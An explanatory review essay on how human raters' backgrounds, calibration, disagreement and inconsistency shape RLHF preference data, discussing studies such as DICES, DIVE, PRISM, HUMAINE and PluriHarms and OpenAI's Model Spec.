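If calibration leads raters to judge as the developer would, whether that is a success depends on what the ratings are for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two purposes. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief set out in guidelines, so disagreement is a sign that someone has made a mistake or that the guidelines need work. Descriptive annotation records what different people believe, so disagreement may be the most useful thing in the data. The researchers don't consider either approach better in general, but they criticize projects that choose neither and end up with labels that represent no clear policy or population.

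Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, applied this distinction to the data used to train chatbots. They classed OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT reviewers as prescriptive and Anthropic's 2022 work, which left "helpful" and "harmful" largely undefined, as descriptive. Some projects were harder to classify, such as LaMDA, for which Google gave raters a detailed definition of safety based on its own principles and then told them to use their common sense.

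A prescriptive approach suits OpenAI's "bugs, not features" position. If the goal is to apply company policy, a rater who favors one party is making an error, and correcting the rater removes skew. But calibration can only bring raters closer to the judgments of the people who write the guidelines and supply the test answers. If those people share a blind spot, well-calibrated raters will reproduce it consistently. Röttger and colleagues recommend diverse annotators even for prescriptive work, partly because no guideline covers every case and partly because implicit biases can survive explicit instructions.

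Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks a further question: why should a rater's judgment count at all? Raters may be an extension of the developer, making the choices its staff would make if they had time. They may be a source of evidence, either about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as a sort of "mini-legislature" that represents the people a model affects. Each role calls for different hiring and different checks:

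| Role of the raters | Whom to hire | How to check their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer | People likely to judge as the developer would | Compare them with the developer's own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether raters agree with one another |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | Do not require agreement with the developer or with one another |
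| Authority | A random, representative sample | Do not require agreement with the developer or with one another |

Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension. The evidence is strong, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and chose raters partly by how well they matched those preferences. On this view, complaining that the raters did not represent the public makes little sense, because they were never supposed to. On the authority view, the 75% cutoff is a serious fault because it takes away the raters' independence, just as a legislature would lose its independence if members lost their seats for disagreeing with the government.

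Coyne also finds inconsistencies within projects. InstructGPT's raters had to say which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which treats them as evidence of other people's views, while the rest of the process treats them as extensions of the researchers. Anthropic did not filter its workers by agreement, but it discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel, which made their judgments less independent. The criticism of InstructGPT seems a little harsh, because Coyne allows that a developer may want its model to follow a community's standards, and hiring people who know those standards then serves the developer's wishes. Ouyang and colleagues did say they wanted raters who were sensitive to different groups. But they tested this sensitivity against their own labels, which works only if OpenAI's researchers were already good judges of what those groups find offensive.

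The authority view is a weak objection to a company that never claimed its raters spoke for the public. Ouyang and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that their raters, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences. The view matters more for anyone who hopes to fix value skew by recruiting a representative pool. If the developer then applies an agreement cutoff and corrects the raters who remain, it may undo much of what the recruitment achieved, as in the example of groups X and Y. A company that advertised the diversity of such a pool would be crediting, and perhaps blaming, its raters for decisions that were largely its own.

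Coyne proposes separating the questions. A developer might use experts to judge medical accuracy, its own policy to judge tone, and a representative sample to judge what counts as offensive. This is sensible for ratings that can be split this way, but many can't. A rater comparing two answers about abortion may be weighing all three at once.

### Publishing the rulebook

If raters are extensions of the developer, the developer is responsible for the values they apply, and outsiders need to know what it asked them to do. The 2023 excerpt covered only a few topics. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a public document on how the company wanted its models to behave, was much broader. OpenAI intended researchers and data labelers to use it as guidelines when creating training data. It had not yet used the document in that form, but had based parts of it on earlier instructions for human feedback. In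 *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said the document was meant to help people understand and discuss the choices behind a model's behavior. A February 2025 update put more emphasis on customization and the freedom to explore and debate ideas.

By March 2026, OpenAI was describing its Model Spec mainly as a public reference. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a clear target helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. A rater who had lost a parent to lung cancer might well prefer an answer that raises ethical questions, but would know from the example that OpenAI does not. Readers who disagree with OpenAI about tobacco can also see exactly what to object to.

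The 2026 post lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as the intended readers, but not raters. Raters may still work from the Model Spec or something based on it. OpenAI cautions that the document leaves out some internal policy distinctions, so raters could be following more detailed, unpublished instructions. OpenAI also acknowledges that training sometimes teaches behavior that conflicts with the document.

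Dozens of people at OpenAI have contributed text to the Model Spec, and any employee can propose changes. The company also revises it in response to public feedback. More people can therefore contribute than with InstructGPT, where a few researchers answered raters' questions in a chat room, but OpenAI still approves the final wording.

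## Studies in which different groups rate the same answers

The most direct way to find out whether raters' backgrounds matter is to have many kinds of people rate the same answers using their own judgment, then compare the results. Because every group sees the same answers, one can't look stricter just because it saw worse ones. These studies can show that people differ about identical material, but not that a model trained on the ratings would inherit the difference. Ratings are only one influence on a model, and most of the researchers described here didn't train models on the ratings they collected. Ali and colleagues did, but their ratings are worth examining separately from their models.

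### Ratings of answers about gender

Ali and colleagues had 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot answers on toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (whether the answer took account of the user's feelings), which gave 27,375 ratings. The answers came at random from a shared pool of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs about gender, and about three people rated each pair. Any given man and woman therefore seldom rated the same answer, so the study compares men's and women's average ratings across the pool. Some answers were deliberately extreme because the researchers had told the model to write them as, for example, a believer in patriarchy.

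The researchers used a mixed ordinal regression to separate the effect of gender from those of age, politics, ethnicity and country. An ordinal regression uses only the order of the possible ratings, which the researchers had merged from five steps into three (disagree, neutral and agree). It assumes that each rater has a hidden, continuous impression of how toxic an answer is, and that traits such as gender push this impression up or down by a fixed amount. The rater says "neutral" once the impression passes one threshold and "agree" once it passes a second. The regression is "mixed" because it also adjusts for each participant, since five ratings from one strict person are not five independent pieces of evidence. It makes a similar adjustment for "context", which seems to mean the instruction the language model had received when it wrote the answer.

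The regression produces odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. For toxicity, the odds ratio for men compared with women was 0.82, which the researchers reported as men rating answers 18% less toxic. The 18% is the reduction in a man's odds of choosing a higher category, not in his scores. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would.

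| Rating | Groups compared | Odds ratio | If 50% of the second group agree, share of the first group who would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men and women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men and women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives and liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black and White raters | 1.58 | 61% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives and liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
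| Emotional awareness | Black and White raters | 1.44 | 59% |

According to the paper's abstract, conservatives rated emotional awareness 27.9% higher than liberals did, but in the detailed results that figure is for sensitivity, and the figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%.

The researchers estimated 70 effects, and only these seven were significant. With 70 tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would be expected by chance. The effects of age on helpfulness, of gender on stereotypical bias and of ethnicity on sensitivity remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The gap between men and women on toxicity, which is the first result in the abstract, is weaker (p = 0.002) and does not.

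Raters' politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to their toxicity ratings. Country made no significant difference on any of the five dimensions, even though the German raters read translations. This suggests that replacing American raters with German ones would change little, at least for answers like these, but comparing two wealthy Western countries is a weak test of national differences.

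### A hundred raters on every conversation

Three raters per answer are too few to show how a group feels about a particular answer. Google designed its DICES dataset to make this measurable. According to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), the larger part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India. For the smaller part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of 104 of them after checking for careless work. In every conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on matters such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" meant that the rater considered the reply unsafe.

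Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example from these data. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gap by gender was much smaller, with 61% of women and 55% of men calling it unsafe.

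Black Americans might understandably react more strongly to a joke about lynching, but the researchers chose this conversation as an illustration. With groups this small, a 34-point gap would occur by chance in roughly one closely split conversation in 50, so a few of the 350 could show one even if race made no difference. The overall pattern is less dramatic. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the earlier analysis found no substantial differences in safety ratings by ethnicity or gender alone, only by the two in combination. Homan and colleagues, who combined both parts of the dataset, found the strongest such effects among South Asian and East Asian women. They also found that Indigenous raters were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, but only 10 of their 252 raters were Indigenous. Their statistical method guards against overreading small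 groups by pulling estimates toward the general average when there is little data, but ten people still can't represent Indigenous people in general.

Google's in-house safety experts also labeled the 350 DICES conversations that the crowd rated. On 30% of them, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's majority vote was "safe". The reverse was true on 4%. For a developer deciding who should label conversations like these, the choice between experts and a crowd could matter more than the crowd's demographic makeup.

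### Images chosen to divide people

DIVE, a later dataset from Google, applies the same idea to pictures. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups of nearly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image a model had made from it. Every pair received ratings from at least 20 groups. The researchers had favored pairs on which Google's trained safety raters were split, so the images were more divisive than a typical sample, and overall agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.24.

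If a woman and a man rate the same image, the probability that the woman gives the higher harm score is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference (the standard test counts a tie as half). The largest difference between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57. For age groups, the largest probability was only 0.503, which was statistically significant but of no practical importance.

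Those figures come from asking raters how harmful they personally found the image. When raters were asked how harmful other people would find it, the gap between women and men shrank to 0.52 and the gap between Black and White raters to 0.53. Groups seem to differ less in what they think offends others than in what offends them personally. A developer could therefore narrow group differences just by changing the question, but this would hide some of what bothers people.

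Rastogi and colleagues also checked whether people in a group agree more with one another than with outsiders. They used an index that Prabhakaran and colleagues had proposed for this purpose:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement. The fraction needs both halves because agreement inside a group may be high only because the images are easy to judge. To test whether a value above 1 could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues randomly reassign the demographic profiles among the raters many times and count how often the shuffled groups score as high as the real one.

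In DIVE, the index was 1.04 for women, 0.98 for men and 1.12 for Black raters. It reached about 1.3 for Black Millennials and 1.4 for Black members of Generation Z. If raters from different groups agree at an alpha of 0.24, an index of 1.4 corresponds to an alpha of about 0.34 within the group, so even members of the most cohesive group disagreed a lot with one another. Of the 41 groups and subgroups tested, only those three sets of Black raters had a significant index after correction for the number of tests. Knowing that two raters shared a gender, an age group or both did very little to predict whether they would agree.

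### When raters choose the topic

Fixed answers make groups easier to compare, but the researchers above mostly chose provocative ones. Two large projects let participants hold their own conversations instead. The better known is PRISM, released in 2024 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to be representative of the United States and the United Kingdom. Most of them then held about six conversations each, for a total of 8,011 conversations across 21 language models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers asked participants to hold some conversations about their values and some about a subject that divides people in their community, but didn't tell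 them what counted as a good answer.

Before the conversations, participants also rated the importance of various chatbot qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. This disagreement complicates any plan to match a model to its users' values, since some users do not want a chatbot to share their values.

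PRISM is less suited to measuring how groups differ in their ratings. Participants wrote their own prompts, so if Brazilians gave lower scores than Canadians, the Brazilians might have had different tastes or asked harder questions. Some groups favored certain topics, although people from many backgrounds wrote about every topic. All participants spoke English, and the sample leaned toward White, Western and educated people.

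HUMAINE has the same limitation but far more participants. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and sorted them into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics within each country. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models from a pool of 28, then chose the better one or declared a tie. To analyze the choices, the researchers extended the Bradley-Terry formula, which normally leaves out the rater, by adjusting each model's general score for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics.

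Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group was on average 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

However, ranks can make small differences look large. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in score could move one several places. Older and younger people may also have talked about different things. The three authors work for Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies and so has a commercial interest in showing that samples matter, though they have released their data for others to check.

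Most conversations in HUMAINE had little to do with values, since over 70% were requests for information. When participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, they declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. The age differences in HUMAINE may therefore mostly reflect preferences about style and usefulness. They do not necessarily conflict with the result from DIVE, where the question was about harm and age hardly mattered.

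### How well demographics predict a person's ratings

Other studies have tested whether knowing a person's demographics helps predict how that person will rate something, and have mostly found that it doesn't help much. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites 2023 work by Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues, who added demographic groups to a model that predicts individual ratings and saw limited gains. Xu and Jurgens connect such results to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Women in DIVE gave slightly higher harm scores than men, but that difference is a poor basis for predicting that a particular woman will be stricter than a particular man.

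Orlikowski and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with five datasets that link each rating to the person who gave it. According to *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), demographic labels predicted a person's ratings less well than that person's own earlier ratings did. Earlier ratings reflect everything that makes someone strict or lenient, including any effect of demographics, so they would probably predict better even if demographics mattered a good deal. Still, the result suggests that age, gender and race don't capture most of what distinguishes one rater from another.

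Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people from different world regions to rate how offensive 4,554 online comments were. They found that region made a difference, but according to Xu and Jurgens, the team's 2024 analysis showed that raters' moral values had a stronger influence than geographic or cultural background. If so, a developer who wants a range of views would do better to ask prospective raters about their values than about their nationality.

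Disagreement in these data was widespread. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) calculated that a rater departed from the majority about 47% of the time. They also calculated that everyone who rated a comment gave it the same score in only 0.5% of cases, but this figure is less useful because unanimity is unlikely with about 32 raters per comment and a five-point scale. Even if every rater had a 90% chance of choosing the same point, all 32 would do so only about 3% of the time. Ali and colleagues also found low agreement within groups. If politics largely determined what people find toxic, two conservatives should agree with each other far more than they did.

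Whether demographics matter also depends on the material being rated and on which demographic groups are compared. Homan and colleagues describe 2022 research in which raters' demographics were related to how often they flagged anti-Black posts, but less so for posts that were merely vulgar or written in African American English. Xu and Jurgens report that demographics do not consistently explain disagreement on tasks with less social content, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a study of sentiment ratings that found systematic differences between racial groups but none between men and women.

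By contrast, Occhipinti and colleagues cite POPQUORN, a dataset that Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens released in 2023, as evidence that people's judgments vary partly with their backgrounds. The portion they reanalyzed includes 12,489 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are, from 251 people, and almost twice as many ratings of how polite work emails are. POPQUORN is also part of the collection that Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2025. Some of the same ratings have therefore been used as evidence both that demographics matter and that they predict little, so the two sides are probably measuring different things rather than contradicting each other.

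Averages can hide differences between groups as well as exaggerate them. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment about abortion laws that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. Both groups had the same average, but the men all chose points near the middle of the scale, whereas two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. Eight people are too few to support conclusions about men and women in general, but comparing only averages would miss such a pattern in a sample of any size.

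### Small gaps and large datasets

A difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting individuals and still change what a fine-tuned model learns. Suppose raters from two groups are choosing between a blunt answer and a cautious one. In each group, the raters' preference for caution follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 in group A and 0.25 in group B. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one from B will have the stronger preference for caution 57% of the time, which matches the gap between Black and White raters in DIVE. The two curves overlap by about 90%.

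Now suppose that raters choose the cautious answer if their taste for caution is above 0.125, halfway between the two averages:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Average taste for caution** | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Share choosing the cautious answer** | 45% | 55% |
| **Cautious choices in 10,000 similar comparisons** | about 4,500 | about 5,500 |
| **Score of the cautious answer relative to the blunt one** | −0.20 | +0.20 |

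Knowing a rater's group does little to help predict that rater's choices. In an even mix of groups A and B, half of the raters choose each answer, so a blind guess is right 50% of the time. Knowing the rater's group raises this to 55%. Group membership accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in taste, and results like this lead researchers to conclude that demographics add little.

A developer with 10,000 comparisons from different raters could easily detect the same gap, because the totals would differ by 1,000 and chance would rarely move either one by more than about 100. As the last row of the table shows, a Bradley-Terry reward model would score the blunt answer higher if trained on group A's ratings and the cautious answer higher if trained on group B's. Reinforcement learning with these two reward models would then push the language model in opposite directions. Averaging over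 thousands of ratings cancels out most of the disagreement between individuals but leaves any small lean that a whole group shares.

This example puts the cutoff where the gap between the groups matters most. If 90% of group A preferred the cautious answer, about 94% of group B would, and a model trained on either group would learn to be cautious. Real rater pools mix the groups, so raising group B's share from 30% to 50% would move the overall preference for the cautious answer only from 48% to 50%. Detailed instructions to raters could also shrink the gap before training began.

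A simulation by Rastogi and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often a group's lean would change a verdict. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and repeated this 100 times. They counted an image if, in at least half of the draws, the group would flag it as unsafe and the others would pass it. Two groups with identical views would split this way in at most about a quarter of draws, so chance is unlikely to explain many of the cases. Of the 450 images that the researchers had classed as possibly biased, Black, Latino and South Asian raters would each have flagged between 24 and 28 that the remaining raters would have passed. That is about 6%, but the set was chosen partly because people disagreed about the images, so the share among ordinary chatbot answers would probably be smaller.

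## Whether disagreement reflects values, and how many raters are enough

People who share an age, a gender or a political label still rate the same answers very differently, and the studies of group ratings mostly could not determine why. If the disagreement comes from mistakes, a developer can collect more ratings and average them, but if it comes from different values, the average hides a conflict that somebody ought to settle deliberately.

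| Why two raters disagree | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One rater overlooks a false claim | Training, checks or more ratings |
| Ambiguous prompt | A user tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and it is unclear what the user expects | More context |
| Different readings of a criterion | One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive | Clearer instructions |
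| Answers made up on the spot | A rater with no view on the matter picks whatever comes to mind | Better questions, or leaving the rating out |
| Settled difference of value | Two raters disagree about abortion and would still disagree next year | A decision about whose view to follow |

Asking raters the same question twice gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement is unrelated to differences between people. If all raters held the same views and were equally inconsistent, two raters would disagree about as often as one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. Xu and Jurgens cite 2025 research by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, raters with identical views would agree about 75% of the time, close to the roughly 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters. The tasks were different,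 so the comparison is loose, but InstructGPT's 27% disagreement rate could arise with hardly any difference in values.

### What raters disagreed about in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual ratings behind two public preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters favored different answers and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

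The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs, starting with 100 from each dataset, and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
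| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. However, some of these preferences, such as one for short answers, have little to do with moral values. In one pair, raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The causes of disagreement closest to values, such as safety and how to refuse, were fairly common in MultiPref and almost absent from HelpSteer2, so the role of values depends heavily on which prompts a developer collects.

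The breakdown also can't rule out carelessness, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers without asking the raters. If a rater chose at random between a long answer and a short one, any resulting disagreement would look like one about length.

Even disagreements about length cause problems when a reward model is trained on them. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 after merging the ratings for each answer. When raters agreed on which of two answers was better, the model scored that answer 1.57 points higher, on a scale based on 1-to-5 ratings. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was still 1.34 points. A chatbot trained with these scores would be rewarded nearly as strongly for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer everyone liked.

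### Ratings with no opinion behind them

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often may not, and that researchers should check this before debating how to combine ratings. The paper draws on a long line of survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse called these responses non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

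Other people do have relevant beliefs but construct a preference only when someone asks. Their answer depends on what they notice. For example, the same treatment sounds better when described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such answers carry some information, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also point out that repeating questions won't reveal different readings of "helpful", because a rater can apply an unusual definition consistently.

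To look for non-attitudes, the researchers checked how often a participant in the PRISM conversations scored similar material at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. An appendix reports 55% for a wider set of 43,933 pairs, but the researchers matched those pairs by prompt. PRISM participants often scored several models' answers to the same prompt, so much of the 55% may come from people liking one answer more than another.

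Of the 136 cases, only 44 involved the same prompt, answer and model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes such as not reading the answer, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

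Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, while 18 were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. The 44 cases are therefore good evidence that people score small talk erratically, but weak evidence about how firmly raters hold moral views. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers used the type of content to help decide whether a stable preference was plausible.

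Their other source is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The *PluriHarms* researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, then selected mostly borderline ones for rating.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this set, and a single researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. On those three, raters' two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Somebody could see sabotage in the first request and reckless engineering in the second,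 but it is hard to see how the second could be completely harmless.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Inconsistency would matter more if it leaned in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that it does. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so they used an indirect measure. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, and each theme in which that person had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

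inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the scores vary as much within a theme as among unrelated prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of a weak or absent preference. Most raters averaged below 1.

The less consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13.19 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. The ratio correlated at −0.65 with the mean harm score. According to the abstract, filtering out the inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

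Both figures seem to overstate what filtering does. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6% comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and recorded whether most of them gave a score above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from consistent raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from inconsistent raters changed it for 11. The total is 28 prompts, or just under 19%, which is probably the source of the figure. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changes only the 17, or about 11%. Some of those prompts may have been nearly tied, so that keeping a random half of the raters would also have changed their labels.

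There is a deeper problem with the ratio, which can be high for a rater who is perfectly consistent. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that run from mild to severe, and random groups of each rater's scores have a variance of 1,000:

| | Scores, from mildest to most severe | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict rater** | 85, 90, 95, 100, 100 | 42.5 | 0.04 |
| **Lenient rater** | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

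Both raters rank the prompts sensibly, and the lenient rater distinguishes between them more clearly. Yet the ratio makes the strict rater look very consistent and the lenient one no better than random, because scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary. PluriHarms includes prompts of graded severity, so this could easily happen in the real data.

The result does not follow automatically from the measure, though, because dividing by each rater's own spread removes part of the link between variance and the mean. Someone who scores everything near 100 has a small variance in both the numerator and the denominator. It is still unclear how much of the 13-point gap comes from unstable opinions and how much from the way people use the scale. The ratio also varied much more between themes than between raters (variances of 0.036 and 0.008), so it may reflect the prompts more than the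 people. A better test would check whether raters who contradict themselves on repeated prompts also give lower harm scores.

None of the 14 rater traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested in PluriHarms, including gender, age, education and politics, significantly predicted the ratio at the 5% level. Traits predicted the harm scores themselves somewhat better, but Li and colleagues found that they explained only about 2% of the variation, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Some of that difference comes from the study's design, because the prompts ranged from harmless to extreme.

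Developers therefore can't expect to screen out inconsistent raters by demographics, but they can test for inconsistency directly. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

### Could stress shift many raters at once?

Averaging would not remove a shift that affects many raters' judgments at once, just as it would not remove a bias that a whole group shares. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distressing or exhausting work could cause such a shift. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over those that move on to advice.

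This hypothesis comes with a plan for testing it, but there is no direct evidence for it yet. The supporting evidence comes mainly from content moderators, many of whom see violent material all day under high quotas and with little support. People who compare chatbot answers may or may not work in similar conditions. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which fatigue changed raters' responses over time, so the general idea is plausible. But OpenAI's summarization project found no drift in one measure of its raters' preferences over several months, though those raters were judging summaries of Reddit posts, which are rarely traumatic.

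Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use invented numbers to show how a shift in raters' choices would affect a fine-tuned model. Suppose raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain raises the chance that they pick the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. If the two answers would otherwise be tied, the comforting one wins 53% of the time, however many raters there are. A Bradley-Terry reward model would score it about 0.12 points higher. Fine-tuning can magnify this small difference. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the best-fitting language model would have more than three times the original odds of giving the comforting answer rather than the other one.

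The hypothesis leads to five predictions. The most direct is that raters prefer unconditional comfort more strongly as they see more distressing content, but checking this would require a company's private rating records. Outsiders could test whether models are especially comforting on prompts about grief or loneliness but not on factual ones. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts in four categories. The pilot would apply it to three versions of Tülu 3 from successive stages of training, only to test whether the measurements work. Even a clear pattern in released models would not show that stressed raters caused it, because a company may simply want a warm chatbot.

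### How many raters does each answer need?

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a developer picks raters at random and follows the majority. A panel of three will choose B 35% of the time. A panel of 25 will still choose B about 15% of the time.

| Share of people who prefer A | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43% | 41% | 31% | 16% |
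| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

*Chance that the majority of a random panel chooses B*

Three raters are reasonably reliable when people mostly agree, but little better than one when they don't. Small panels also often fail to show that an answer is controversial. If people are evenly split, three raters will be unanimous a quarter of the time, compared with about 6% for five raters and 0.2% for ten. A developer who assumes an answer is uncontested because three raters agree will therefore misclassify many close disputes.

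### More answers or more raters?

Most developers can't afford 25 ratings on everything, so they have to divide a fixed budget between items and raters. The best division depends on the purpose. If the goal is to estimate an average score over many items, and different people rate each one, then

variance of the estimate = V_items / N + V_raters / (N × K)

where N is the number of items, K is the number of raters per item, V_items is how much the items differ from one another, and V_raters is how much raters differ on the same item. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, N × K is fixed and the second term stays the same whatever the developer does. Spreading the ratings over more items always shrinks the first term. If both kinds of variance equal 1, one rating on each of 1,000 items gives a variance of 0.002, while ten ratings on each of 100 items give 0.011.

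This helps explain why one rating per item is often good enough for training. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats one label per comparison as typical of preference data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training a chatbot already in use, reports an experiment with three raters on each pair of answers. A reward model trained on all the ratings, including conflicting ones, predicted single ratings 59–62% of the time and unanimous verdicts 71–72%. The researchers concluded that single ratings can guide training but are too noisy for testing. However, unanimous pairs are probably also easier to predict.

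Results on evaluation are mixed, but two favor collecting one rating each on more items over several ratings each on fewer. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rankings of translation systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt for large budgets, which holds under particular assumptions about choices between two options.

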